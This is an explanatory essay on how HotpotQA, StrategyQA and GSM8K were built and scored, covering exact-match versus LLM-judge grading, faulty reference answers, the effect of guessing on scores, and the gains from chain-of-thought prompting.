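Nguyen Phu, Nguyen Quang and colleagues (2026) report even higher figures in *HyperProve*. Their system splits a question into smaller ones, answers the first, and uses that answer to search for the next fact, as a person would go from the tournament to Hield and then to his team. It put 96.2% of the needed paragraphs among its top ten results. Another language model, acting as judge, accepted 91.3% of the system's answers as meaning the same as the reference answers. When the model answering the questions used an ordinary one-step search instead, it got 68.1%.

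These figures are hard to compare with the 56% from 2018. HyperProve searched 11,656 passages for MuSiQue, and its HotpotQA collection was probably closer to that size than to the five million paragraphs of the full-wiki setting. A system that searched the live web would face a different problem, because some reference answers are out of date. For example, the reference answer to the Hield question is the Sacramento Kings, a team he has since left.

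### Right answers that do not match

HyperProve's answers were an exact match only 63.9% of the time, 27 points below the share that the judge accepted. Ho, Huang and colleagues (2025) examined why such gaps arise in *Reassessing Extractive QA Datasets at Scale*. They gave eight language models questions from HotpotQA and three similar sets, along with the paragraphs, and had other models judge the answers. In one case, the reference answer to why a film director died is "stroke", and the model wrote that he had died due to complications from a stroke. The model's answer is correct, but it scores 0 on exact match and about 0.2 on F1 because of the extra words. The problem was smaller in 2018 because models that copy a phrase from the text tend to produce the same kind of answer as workers who did the same, whereas chat models tend to answer in sentences.

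The table shows HotpotQA results from the two studies, which used different questions. Ho and colleagues gave the models the paragraphs, while the systems in the *HyperProve* study had to search for them.

| System | Study | Exact match | F1 | Accepted by a judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x7B | Ho and colleagues | 7.1 | 26.1 | 84.6 |
| Qwen 2 7B | Ho and colleagues | 41.2 | 56.9 | 82.4 |
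| Qwen 2 72B | Ho and colleagues | 38.4 | 55.0 | 91.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | Ho and colleagues | 56.4 | 72.9 | 88.7 |
| HyperGraphRAG | Nguyen Phu and colleagues | 63.9 | 73.8 | 77.9 |
| PropRAG | Nguyen Phu and colleagues | 57.8 | 73.8 | 85.8 |
| HyperProve | Nguyen Phu and colleagues | 63.9 | 76.6 | 91.3 |

Exact match lowers some systems' scores more than others, so it ranks some systems incorrectly. The small Qwen 2 model beats one ten times its size on exact match, but the larger model is nine points ahead in the judge's scores. HyperGraphRAG and HyperProve tie on exact match but are 13 points apart in the judge's scores.

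Ho and colleagues also labelled 1,288 answers from the four sets by hand and checked how well each score agreed with the human labels. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none, exact match averaged 0.22 and F1 0.40. The best judge, Qwen 2.5 72B, averaged 0.85, but its agreement fell to 0.35 on occupations. For example, when asked what profession two people shared, a model listed actor, screenwriter, film director, film producer and singer, while the reference answer was "actor". The human marked the list wrong because it didn't identify what the two had in common, but the judge accepted it. Judged scores can therefore be somewhat too high for models that list every possibility.

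Other researchers have also moved away from strict matching. *Long-Context Reasoning Through Proxy-Based Chain-of-Thought Tuning* (2026) uses GPT-5-mini to judge HotpotQA answers. In *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026) accepted correct HotpotQA answers in any format, although they required a fixed format for their main results on three other benchmarks.

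Exact match takes little compute, and a model can't pass it by persuading a judge, which may be why it is still used as a training reward. But an agent trained on it partly learns how crowd workers phrase their answers. This would also explain why the best full-wiki system of 2021 scored higher than HyperProve did five years later on both exact match (67.5) and F1 (80.5). Systems on the official ranking typically trained on HotpotQA's own answers, whereas HyperProve uses a general language model without that training.

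Neither method works when the reference answer is wrong. Ho and colleagues drew 50 questions from each of their four datasets to label by hand and discarded 39 of the 200 for this reason. The rate for HotpotQA is probably well below that average of about a fifth, since the strictest of their three main judges accepted 91.5% of Qwen 2 72B's answers to its questions. But as with GSM8K, even a modest rate of wrong reference answers matters for systems that score above 90%.

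## StrategyQA: working out which facts a yes/no question needs

The steps needed to answer a HotpotQA question are clear from its wording. If it asks which team a tournament's most valuable player plays for, the solver knows to identify the player and then the team. StrategyQA questions are short and their wording doesn't include these steps, so the solver has to decide which facts would settle the question.

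### What makes a question implicit

"Did Aristotle use a laptop?" has the same solution as "Was Aristotle alive when the laptop was invented?", but the first question is implicit and the second is explicit. Geva and colleagues say that a precise definition of an implicit question is elusive, because people can word the same thing in many ways. As a rule of thumb, they call a question explicit if someone can write its decomposition using only the question's own words, their inflections, and function words such as "the" and "when", and implicit if the decomposition needs new content words. The longer Aristotle question can be split into "When was Aristotle alive?" and "When was the laptop invented?", but splitting the shorter one requires adding "alive" and "invented", or words like them.

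Whether a question counts as explicit depends on the decomposition chosen. A solver could also ask what items Aristotle used and check whether a laptop was among them. Geva and colleagues count this decomposition as explicit, although "items" is strictly a new word. The bigger problem is that no Wikipedia article lists everything Aristotle used. Geva and colleagues ruled out questions that can only be answered from such a list, such as whether Justin Bieber owns a Zune (an old music player), and questions with no definite answer, such as whether a hamburger counts as a sandwich.

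Whether a question is implicit depends partly on what Wikipedia contains. "Are sharks faster than crabs?" is explicit, since a solver can look up both speeds. "Are more watermelons grown in Texas than in Antarctica?" has much the same form, but Geva and colleagues class it as implicit because the sensible way to answer it is to think about the climate. A solver with a complete table of watermelon harvests could answer it without considering climate.

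Their decomposition of "Can a microwave melt a Toyota Prius battery?" has four steps:

1. What kind of battery does a Toyota Prius use?
2. What type of material is that battery made of?
3. What is the melting point of that material?
4. Can a microwave's temperature reach at least that point?

Each of the last three steps uses the answer to the one before. The material is like a bridge entity in HotpotQA, but nothing in the question suggests that it matters. The question is implicit under the rule of thumb because it contains neither "material" nor "temperature". "Melting" would not count as new, because it is an inflection of "melt". The first three steps are *retrieval* steps, which a short passage of text can answer. The last also needs an *operation*, a logical step on earlier answers, in this case comparing two temperatures. The first step has more than one correct answer, since Toyota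 has used both nickel–metal hydride and lithium-ion batteries in the Prius.

### Writing questions that models got wrong

Workers who see a whole paragraph, as HotpotQA's did, tend to reuse its words in their questions. Geva and colleagues instead gave each Mechanical Turk worker the title of a popular Wikipedia page, such as "silk", with a short description. They also told the worker whether the answer had to be yes or no, and more often requested whichever answer was rarer so far. Workers wrote the question and the facts needed to answer it, using their own knowledge and web searches.

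Two groups of models then answered each question. All were versions of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, that the team had trained further on other question sets. The five models in the first group stayed fixed, and the team rejected any question that at least four of them got right. The team retrained the three models in the second group after every 1,000 questions, using the data collected so far, so that they would learn patterns in the writers' questions. It rejected any question that all three got right. This filtering removed 3,305 questions, more than half of those written.

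When answers are yes or no, this kind of filter can't separate knowledge from lucky guesses. If the five fixed models had guessed independently, at least four would have been right on about 19% of questions (6 in 32), so the team probably threw away some good questions. The filter also tended to keep questions whose wording led the models to the wrong answer, so, as with HotpotQA, similar models' first scores were low partly by design.

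Twenty-three people wrote the 2,290 training questions, and six others wrote the 490 test questions, so a model cannot do well on the test by learning the habits of the people who wrote its training questions. The wording also has few patterns for a model to exploit. Questions average fewer than ten words, compared with 13.7 in HotpotQA, and the most common three-word phrase occurs in about 1% of them, compared with 9.2% in HotpotQA. The reasoning varies too. In a sample of 100 questions, the most common type of strategy was physical, as in "Can human nails carve a statue out of quartz?", and accounted for only 13%. Comparing dates accounted for 10%.

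### Decompositions, evidence and checks

A second worker wrote the decomposition after seeing the question, the answer and the writer's facts. For each step, they had to name a Wikipedia page likely to contain the answer, which discouraged steps like listing Aristotle's possessions. Three more workers each searched Wikipedia for paragraphs to support every retrieval step. Workers marked 55 answers as wrong, and the team dropped those questions, leaving 2,780.

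The average decomposition has 2.9 steps, but the average question comes with only 2.3 paragraphs, because steps that just compare earlier answers need no text. Other researchers sometimes mix up these counts. *LAKEQA* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for searching very large file collections, lists StrategyQA's "reasoning intensity" as 2.94 and HotpotQA's as 2.00. It defines the term as the number of documents or hops a task needs, but the StrategyQA figure matches the length of its decompositions. The two datasets are much closer in number of paragraphs.

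Geva and colleagues had two experts from their own team check 100 training questions. On average, they judged 81% to be both multi-step and implicit, so nearly a fifth of the set does not test the implicit multi-step reasoning StrategyQA is known for. Most of the rest (14.5%) needed several steps but were explicit, like the question about sharks and crabs.

The experts, who had access to the web, also reviewed the answers to 100 questions. They agreed with 94%, disagreed with 2%, and found the other 4% ambiguous or impossible to settle. They could see the official answers, and it's easier to accept an answer than to arrive at it unaided, so 94% is probably a little high.

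In another check, two workers each decomposed the same 50 questions, and their decompositions followed the same reasoning for 44 of them. This suggests that most questions have one natural strategy, but decomposers normally saw the question writer's facts, which may explain some of the agreement.

### The 2021 results

Geva and colleagues first trained the original paper's main model, a RoBERTa, on three other question sets. One tested reasoning with numbers in paragraphs, and the other two consisted of yes/no questions. They then trained versions of it on StrategyQA with different kinds of help.

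| What the model received | Accuracy on the 490 test questions |
|---|---|
| Nothing (it always gives the most common answer, "no") | 53.9% |
| The question alone | 63.6% |
| The question and paragraphs found by a search on its words | 63.6% |
| The question and paragraphs found by a search on the human decomposition | 62.0% |
| The question and the paragraphs that workers had matched to it | 70.7% |
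| The matched paragraphs and the decomposition, with earlier steps already answered | 72.0% |

The first two rows show how well a model does with no text to read. The gain of almost ten points could come from the many facts about the world that RoBERTa learned in training, or from bias. For example, a model that answers "no" whenever a question pairs an ancient person with a modern device will be right about Aristotle without having learned any dates.

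One result counts against a simple bias in StrategyQA itself. A plain RoBERTa, trained on the same StrategyQA questions but not on the three other sets, scored only 53.6%, even with searched paragraphs to read. The extra ten points therefore depended on the other sets, which could have taught the model useful facts or general habits about which yes/no questions tend to have the answer "no". The team did not report the plain model's score on the question alone, so irrelevant paragraphs may also have held it back. The results do not separate knowledge from bias, and both can affect the answer to a single question.

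Search did not improve accuracy. The search program matched words, and a question about Aristotle using a laptop shares few words with a paragraph on the history of computers. Its top ten results included 17% of the matched paragraphs. Searching with the human decomposition raised this to 28%, but accuracy still did not improve. People searching for the same kind of evidence found 51% of the paragraphs without the decomposition and 59% with it. The human figures are low partly because several paragraphs can support the same step.

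Giving the model the matched paragraphs raised accuracy by seven points. These remove the need to search and much of the need to work out a strategy, since a solver given paragraphs on Aristotle's life and the first laptops can easily see that the dates matter. Even with this help, the model got 29% of the questions wrong.

In the last row, a separate model answered the earlier steps, and RoBERTa answered only the final one. Geva and colleagues take the result as evidence that decompositions are useful. But the gain over the paragraphs alone is 1.3 points, about six questions, and scores varied by about a point between training runs. Another version, which received the paragraphs and the final step without the earlier answers filled in, scored only 65.2%. The model missed 28% of the questions even when people had supplied the strategy, so much of the difficulty in 2021 seems to have been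 in reading and combining facts. Some of those errors may have come from the model that answered the earlier steps.

The team also trained a model to write decompositions. Its steps were well formed but often followed the wrong strategy. For the question of whether a lifeboat can rescue people in the Hooke Sea, the steps compared the depth of the sea with how deep a lifeboat can dive.

People did much better, answering 87% of 100 sampled questions correctly. They were the researchers themselves, and they could search Wikipedia. They could also reveal a question's decomposition, which they did for 14% of the questions. They needed only 1.25 searches per question on average because they already knew many of the facts. They failed on 10% of the questions mainly because they could not find the evidence, and on 3% because the question was ambiguous. Other people might score lower, since the researchers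 knew what kind of reasoning the questions were meant to require.

### Newer models

In *ProEval*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash, a 2025 model from Google, failed 17.3% of randomly drawn StrategyQA questions, compared with 7.0% on GSM8K. The real gap is wider because lucky guesses hide some failures on yes/no questions.

Faulty reference answers probably account for only part of the 17.3%. If the 2021 check is right, a model that answered every sound question correctly and guessed on the ambiguous ones would score about 96%. However, Huang and colleagues found that models tend to succeed and fail on the same StrategyQA questions. This could be because some questions are harder, or because some reference answers are wrong and good models all miss those questions.

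Huang and colleagues also had Gemini 3 Pro write new StrategyQA-style questions and their answers. In one version it wrote freely, and in another a program used earlier results to steer it toward questions the tested model was likely to fail. The table shows the share of questions each model failed.

| Model | Questions written freely | Questions aimed at likely failures |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.5% | 67.8% |
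| Qwen3 32B | 15.2% | 44.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30.3% | 33.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 8.3% | 24.6% |
| GPT-5 | 5.1% | 18.9% |

GPT-5 therefore answered about 95% of the freely written questions as expected. These figures are not StrategyQA scores. The models faced different sets of generated questions, which may be why Gemini 2.5 Flash did worse than two smaller models in the first column.

The answer key is also unreliable. The researchers solved 80 generated questions by hand, some of them math problems, and found that Gemini 3 Pro got 8 wrong. On 5 of the 8, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave the same wrong answer, which the key would count as correct. One listed failure is a question about whether a diesel generator can produce electricity when it is out of fuel. The model seems unlikely to have got this wrong, so the key may be at fault.

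Discussion does not necessarily help a model pick the right facts. *CuriousTogether* (2026) had several copies of Qwen-14B discuss each question, with an added phase in which they asked one another questions. On StrategyQA, they did no better than a single copy working alone. In one case, the discussion drifted to a related but irrelevant reading of the question. The questioning phase helped most when a question was ambiguous.

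### Which questions a score covers

The public version of the 490 test questions comes without answers, so many researchers test models on the training questions instead. Huang and colleagues do not say which 1,603 questions they used, but that is exactly 70% of the 2,290 training questions. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) reports 1,809 training questions and 229 test questions. It calls the 229 the original test set, but that set has 490 questions, and 229 is exactly a tenth of 2,290.

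If the 229 questions are a random part of the training set, the same people probably wrote questions on both sides of the split, whereas the original split kept the writers separate. Also, with only 229 questions, a score of around 83% has a margin of error of about five points either way, enough to hide most differences between similar models.

Researchers also change what the model has to do. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026), a study of whether models' answers depend on written reasoning, uses 2,290 questions and puts each one's facts, decomposition and evidence in the prompt, so the model no longer has to infer a strategy. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) puts several StrategyQA questions in one prompt and accepts only "yes" or "no" for each. The model has to choose and combine the facts for each question without writing out its reasoning, while keeping the questions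 separate.

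## How these questions differ from GSM8K arithmetic problems

A StrategyQA question leaves out the facts needed to answer it, whereas a GSM8K problem gives nearly all of them and the solver has to work out what to do with the numbers. *Benchmarking EngGPT2-16B-A3B against Comparable Italian and International Open-source LLMs* (2026) gives the usual description, that a GSM8K problem typically requires a sequence of arithmetic operations "rather than retrieving a direct fact". This is broadly right, but the datasets also differ in how easy each step is to check, how much one mistake affects later steps, and how much guessing can raise a score.

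### How OpenAI built GSM8K

Cobbe and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork to write the first thousand GSM8K problems, and collected the rest with Surge AI, a data-labelling company. To help the writers get started, the team gave them some questions drafted by the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, which the writers could use unchanged, edit or ignore. The team asked writers not to reuse settings or templates, and gave them feedback based on a measure of how similar their problems were.

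Workers then solved every problem again, but never one they had written. The team repaired or discarded any problem whose answers didn't match. In a second check on a smaller subset, workers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems, and the team based its estimate of serious errors on that figure. The paper describes no step that removed problems models could already solve. Filtering therefore contributed less to the first low scores on GSM8K than to those on HotpotQA and StrategyQA.

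Each GSM8K entry consists of a question and a written solution that ends in a single number. *LLMs Think with DAGs* (2026) reproduces one in which Ernesto is 11 and, in three years, Jayden will be half Ernesto's age. In the solution, Ernesto will be 14 and Jayden 7 at that point, so Jayden is 4 now.

### Scores near 100% on a test with errors

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues extrapolated from their results that a model would need 10^16 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, to solve 80% of GSM8K problems. That is about 57,000 times as many as GPT-3 had. They used this estimate to argue, correctly, for finding a better method than building larger models. ERNIE 5.0, from the Chinese company Baidu, solves nearly every GSM8K problem, though the *ERNIE 5.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes it as having on the order of a trillion parameters, a ten-thousandth of the estimate.

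CodeSOTA's *gsm8k math*, a web page that collects benchmark results, listed ERNIE 5.0 first in April 2026 with 99.7%, followed by MiMo-V2.5-Pro with 99.6% and GPT-5 with 99.2%. The public test has 1,319 problems, so these scores mean about 4, 5 and 11 wrong answers. The order of the top models means little, because a few problems decide it and the page combines results from different sources.

Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) note in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* that some developers had already stopped reporting GSM8K when leading models scored about 95%. Baidu leaves GSM8K out of its main tables of language results.

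Vendrow and colleagues gave a sample of the problems to several models, read every problem that at least one model missed, and found faults in about 5% of the sample. If the whole test is similar, around 66 of its 1,319 problems are faulty, or about 22 by OpenAI's lower estimate. ERNIE 5.0 disagreed with the reference answers on only four problems, so it must have matched the reference on many problems that have no sound answer.

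One of the faulty problems shows how this could happen. Ten stalls have 20 cows each, and Mr. Sylas divides 40 new cows equally among "the twenty stalls". The question is how many cows are in eight of the stalls. With twenty stalls, each gets 2 new cows and the answer is 8 × 22 = 176. With ten, each gets 4 and the answer is 8 × 24 = 192. A model may resolve the contradiction as the writer did because it has learned how people write such problems, or because the answer was in its training data. Either way, the last percentage point on GSM8K does not measure skill at arithmetic.

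### Two questions, step by step

In one GSM8K problem from the original paper, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies in a week and shares them equally among 16 people, and the solver must find how many each person gets. One StrategyQA question is whether the President of Mexico can vote in New Mexico primaries, the elections in which parties choose their candidates. The table lists the steps for each and the kind of work each step requires. It includes the step of choosing an approach, which the written solutions leave out.

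| Question | Step | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Beth's cookies | Decide to find the total and divide it by the number of people | Choose an approach |
| | 4 × 2 = 8 dozen | Carry out an operation |
| | A dozen is 12 | Recall a fact |
| | 8 × 12 = 96 cookies | Carry out an operation |
| | 96 ÷ 16 = 6 cookies each | Carry out an operation |
| President of Mexico | Decide that citizenship settles the question | Choose an approach |
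| | Voters in New Mexico must be US citizens | Recall a fact |
| | The President of Mexico must be a Mexican citizen | Recall a fact |
| | These are different requirements, so the answer is no | Carry out an operation |

Both questions involve all three kinds of work, but in different proportions, and their hardest steps differ. In Beth's problem, "shared equally" strongly suggests division, whereas no word in the President of Mexico question points to citizenship. Beth's problem also requires exact arithmetic, while the last step of the other question requires only a comparison.

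Unlike the solution to Beth's problem, the StrategyQA decomposition also leaves some possibilities unchecked. It doesn't consider whether a president could hold both citizenships, or whether someone who lives in Mexico City could register to vote in New Mexico. The answer is still no, but a solver who raised these points would have reasoned more carefully than the dataset requires.

### Where the information comes from

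Beth, her cookies and the 16 people are invented, so a model can't have learned the answer as a fact about the world. It needs the text and a few things any adult knows. Cobbe and colleagues compare GSM8K to CommonsenseQA because both draw on basic background knowledge.

HotpotQA resembles a GSM8K word problem only when the model receives the paragraphs needed to answer the question. The ERNIE 5.0 report lists HotpotQA under "Knowledge", next to SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. ERNIE 5.0 scored 67.1%, and two other models scored 53.1% and 57.1%, all before the training that turns a model into an assistant. The models probably received no paragraphs, since the report uses the score as evidence of their knowledge.

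### Checking a step

A program can check the arithmetic in a GSM8K solution. The published solutions mark each calculation, and when Cobbe and colleagues' models used the same marks, a calculator replaced the model's result with the correct one. *Spherical Brownian Diffusion for Language Modeling* (2026) has the model write each solution as a short Python program, which a computer runs to compare the output with the reference answer.

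These checks can't show whether a calculation was the right one to make. The 2021 paper prints several attempts at a problem in which Jeff and Brad divide $100 and Jeff gets four times as much as Brad. A small model gave Brad the whole $100 and Jeff $400, multiplying correctly but misreading the problem. A larger model correctly reached 5x = 100, where x is Brad's share, but then wrote that x was 25 and gave Jeff $100. The calculator couldn't correct this because it was used only to evaluate "25". A person would notice both errors immediately, because Jeff can't get more than $100 and Brad must get something.

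Checking a StrategyQA step requires evidence, so it takes more work than checking arithmetic and gives a less certain result. Geva and colleagues had workers answer the steps of 100 annotated questions using only the paragraphs that an earlier worker had matched to them. They reached the right answer in 82 cases. In six more, another worker's paragraphs made up for a mistake, and in the remaining 12 the evidence was missing. When two workers looked for evidence for the same step, on average they both chose 43% of the paragraphs that either had chosen. So a model may well have good support for its step even if it cites a paragraph that no worker chose.

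### How exact the answer is

The answer to a GSM8K problem is a number, but a program has to find it in the model's response. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) takes the last number the model writes. If the correct answer is 4, the response "Jayden is 4 now and will be 7 in 3 years" is marked wrong under that rule, because the last number is 3. The EngGPT2 study used both a strict and a more flexible method to find the answer. This problem is similar to the one with exact match on HotpotQA, but easier to solve, because a number like 4 has few alternative spellings.

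StrategyQA's yes-or-no answers are clear, but whether they are right may be a matter of judgment. Geva and colleagues accepted questions whose answers were very likely rather than certain. For example, they consider the answer to whether wood conducts electricity to be no because wood generally doesn't, although damp wood can. Another StrategyQA question asks whether a monocle would be "appropriate" for a cyclops, and the official answer is yes. Some GSM8K answers are wrong, but none depend on what is generally true.

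### How far an early mistake spreads

Cobbe and colleagues wrote that a solution that goes off course quickly becomes unrecoverable, because the model had no way to correct its errors. Models that write long reasoning before answering can now go back and fix a step, but an error that stays in a GSM8K solution nearly always makes the final number wrong. For example, one problem asks how many cookies each person eats if 16 people equally share four batches of two dozen. A solver who thinks a dozen is 10 gets 5 instead of 6.

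In many StrategyQA questions, a factual error is less likely to change the answer than an error in a GSM8K problem. Someone who dates the first laptop to 1960 is wrong by about two decades but still correctly concludes that Aristotle never used one. The mistake matters only if it changes the result of the comparison. In HotpotQA, the effect of an error depends on the type of question. A solver who picks the wrong player as the bridge entity will almost certainly name the wrong team, but a solver comparing two people's ages can get a birth year wrong and still identify the older person. CommonsenseQA questions usually need little or no multi-step reasoning, and the more likely error is to overlook one of the conditions in the question.

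A correct answer on StrategyQA is therefore weaker evidence than one on GSM8K that every step was right, even without any guessing.

### What guessing adds to a score

Suppose a solver knows the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses blindly among *n* options on the rest. Then:

accuracy = *k* + (1 − *k*) / *n*

Rearranging gives the share of answers the solver really knows:

*k* = (accuracy − 1/*n*) / (1 − 1/*n*)

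People scored 87% on StrategyQA, which has two options, so *k* is (0.87 − 0.5) / 0.5, or 74%. On CommonsenseQA, which has five options, the majority vote of five people was right 88.9% of the time, so *k* is (0.889 − 0.2) / 0.8, or 86%. The estimates of *k* differ by 12 points, although the scores differ by less than two.

The correction for guessing also affects comparisons with arithmetic. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 82.7% of StrategyQA questions and 93.0% of GSM8K problems correctly. Its StrategyQA score corresponds to a *k* of about 65%, while guessing adds almost nothing on GSM8K, so the correction widens the gap from about 10 points to nearly 28.

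These estimates depend on the solver either knowing the answer or having no idea, which is often untrue. If a solver could rule out three of the five options on every CommonsenseQA question but had to guess between the other two, it would score 50%. The formula would then estimate that it knew 37.5% of the answers, though it was sure of none. The formula underestimates what solvers know when the wording draws them to a wrong option, since they then do worse than chance on the questions they don't know.

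The formula also seems to go wrong for the human StrategyQA score. The test takers explained each answer, and 86% of their explanations followed the strategy in the dataset's decomposition, which they had seldom looked at. They are unlikely to have guessed on a quarter of the questions, so 74% is probably too low.

Guessing has a larger effect on accuracy when questions have several steps. The table gives the expected accuracy if every step must succeed, steps succeed independently, and a solver that fails any step guesses at random. The table also assumes that guesses at free-form answers, such as numbers or names, are always wrong.

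| Success on each step | Steps | Free answer | Five options | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3 | 73% | 78% | 86% |
| 90% | 8 | 43% | 54% | 72% |
| 99% | 3 | 97% | 98% | 99% |

In the first row, all three steps succeed 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 72.9% of the time. Guessing yes or no gets half of the other 27.1% right, which brings the total to 86%. Three solvers of equal ability could therefore score 73%, 78% and 86% because of the answer format alone. The table also shows how accurate current models must be on each step of a GSM8K problem. To score 99.7%, a model would have to get each step right about 99.85% of the time on two-step problems and more than 99.95% of the time on eight-step problems.

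The assumption of independence is probably too pessimistic. If all three steps failed on the same tenth of the questions, accuracy with a free answer would be 90%, not 73%. Results on repeated attempts suggest that errors do cluster. In *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, arranged in groups of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their chance of getting all 16 attempts on a group right, four for each variant, was between 80.5% and 92.4%. If errors were independent, even a model with 98% accuracy would have managed this only 72% of the time, so the failures must be concentrated on certain prompts.

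The figures don't apply to GSM8K, because the researchers chose prompts that at least one model had failed, and 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading images. The result also concerns repeated attempts at a question rather than steps within one. But it gives some reason to expect that a model that struggles with one step of a problem will also struggle with the others.

### Testing the "conceptual" and "procedural" labels

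Solving a GSM8K problem requires setting up the calculation as well as carrying it out, so it is not purely procedural. Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Reason Abstractly Over Math Word Problems Without CoT?*, tested these two steps separately. In one of their examples, Weng earns $12 an hour and works for 50 minutes. One version of the task required models to give the answer, 10. A second required only the expression, 12 × (50/60), and a third gave models the expression to evaluate. A fourth replaced the numbers with letters, so models had to write x × (y/60).

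Cheng and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. When the models could not write out any reasoning, they were consistently better at writing the expression than at calculating its value. Letting them write out their steps mainly improved the calculation. The researchers conclude that wrong final answers often come from poor arithmetic rather than poor reasoning, and that a single accuracy figure does not show this.

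The comparison is somewhat uneven. A model writing an expression can do some of the working as it goes, because each piece helps with the next, while a model asked for the value must do the whole calculation before writing the first digit. Even with this advantage, and with letters in place of numbers, the largest model still got only 76.8% of the expressions right, and the 8-billion-parameter Llama model got 45.7%. These are small models from 2024, and the results don't show which part, if either, is harder for a model that scores 99%.

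The researchers also examined the Llama model's internal state as it answered simple problems of one or two steps, such as adding or subtracting 5 and 3. Of the layers the model uses to process text, the choice of operation appeared around layers 13 and 14, the numbers appeared at layers 15 and 16, and the calculation began around layer 18. When the researchers copied the internal state from a problem whose answer was x − y into one that required 5 + 3, the model's answer changed from 8 to 2. The model had therefore represented subtraction separately from any particular numbers and could use it in a different problem. This is good evidence that setting up a problem and calculating the answer are separate processes, at least in one model and on very easy problems.

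Ruis and colleagues found evidence that recalling a fact differs from doing a calculation. When they ranked 5 million training documents by influence on the smaller model's responses, the answer appeared in the top 500 for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the mathematical ones. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and zero. The factual figure was probably lower because the larger model's factual questions were more obscure. Many of the influential documents for facts came from Wikipedia and trivia sites, while many of those for calculation came from mathematics, code and question-and-answer sites.

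Ruis and colleagues acknowledge that they searched only a sample of the training data, so the models could have relied on rare documents that the sample missed. But for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions, the sample contained answers to some of the steps, in documents that had little influence. If the models had been looking up answers to such simple sums, these documents should have ranked higher. A more serious limit for the comparison with GSM8K is that the mathematical questions were exercises with no story to interpret, such as calculating (7 − 4) × 7, finding the slope of a line or solving a simple equation.

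Together, the two studies support a distinction between kinds of step. Remembering that a dozen is 12 probably resembles answering a trivia question, even inside a word problem, and multiplying by it resembles other multiplication. Whole questions are harder to classify this way, because the questions about Beth's cookies and the President of Mexico both mix recall, choice and operation. Whole datasets are harder still, because the steps a HotpotQA question requires depend on whether its paragraphs are supplied.

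The same step can require understanding or be routine, depending on how familiar the type of problem is. A pupil who has never shared out money in unequal parts needs some understanding of ratios to see that Jeff and Brad's $100 divides into five equal parts. After 50 such problems, the step is routine, and language models have probably read far more than 50. The same could happen with StrategyQA, where a model that has seen enough questions about dates may look for dates out of habit.

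Neither study tested how a model decides which facts a question depends on, which is the main thing StrategyQA requires and GSM8K does not. Ruis and colleagues asked for facts directly, and Cheng and colleagues gave the models every quantity they needed. The evidence for calling that decision "conceptual" is therefore still missing.

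## What written-out reasoning adds on each kind of question

If a word problem and a StrategyQA question demand different kinds of work, writing out the steps should help a model more on one than on the other. Researchers measure this by asking the same model the same questions twice, once with a chain of thought before the answer and once with a *direct answer* and no working. The gain is the accuracy with a chain of thought minus the accuracy without one.

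### The 2022 experiment

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compared two prompts that each placed a few solved examples before the question. One prompt's examples had only questions and answers, while the other's also included written steps. One StrategyQA example asks whether a pear would sink in water. Its written steps are that a pear's density is about 0.6 g/cm³, which is less than water's, so a pear would float.

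| Model | GSM8K | StrategyQA | CommonsenseQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM (540 billion parameters) | 17.9% → 56.9% | 68.6% → 77.8% | 78.1% → 79.9% |
| Codex | 19.7% → 63.1% | 67.1% → 73.2% | 82.3% → 77.9% |
| GPT-3 (175 billion parameters) | 15.6% → 46.9% | 65.9% → 65.4% | 79.5% → 73.5% |

Writing out its reasoning raised the score of Google's PaLM by 39 points on GSM8K, 9 on StrategyQA and fewer than 2 on CommonsenseQA. The main text of the paper reporting these results gives PaLM's final StrategyQA score as 75.6%, so that gain may have been only 7 points. OpenAI's Codex and GPT-3 both did worse on CommonsenseQA with written-out reasoning.

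On GSM8K, LaMDA, another Google model, scored 6.5% with direct answers and 14.3% with written steps. Three variations narrowed down why the steps helped. LaMDA scored 6.4% when it wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it more computation but no reasoning steps. It scored 6.1% when it wrote the steps after the answer and 5.4% when it wrote only an equation.

One of the equations shows how a model can go wrong when it doesn't reason in words. Mike scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes of a ping pong game and 25% more in the next 20. LaMDA wrote 4 + 20 × 0.25 = 6. It took a quarter of the minutes instead of adding a quarter to the points, and it also miscalculated, because the expression equals 9, which is coincidentally the right answer. With written steps, LaMDA worked out that Mike scored 5 points in the second half and added the first 4.

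In 2024, written steps raised the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1's score on GSM8K from 18.5% to 85.4%. Wei and colleagues had concluded that written steps help only models with around 100 billion parameters, which was true of the models of 2022.

### A wider comparison in 2024

That Llama result comes from Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), who asked in *To CoT or Not to CoT?* whether the gains extend beyond mathematics. They searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared written reasoning with direct answers, for a total of 1,218 comparisons. Where a paper tried several prompts, they took the best of each kind. The average gain was 14.2 points on symbol-manipulation tasks, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On everything else, average accuracy was 56.1% without written reasoning and 56.8% with it.

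They then ran 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. With written-out reasoning, accuracy rose from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical sets, from 45.2% to 56.1% on the symbolic ones, and from 74.8% to 75.7% on the commonsense ones, which included StrategyQA. The table shows the average of the paper's per-model scores on four of the datasets. MuSiQue is the multi-hop set, with questions of up to four hops.

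| Dataset | Average of 14 models | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 32.1% → 84.4% | 58.8% → 95.8% | 18.5% → 85.4% |
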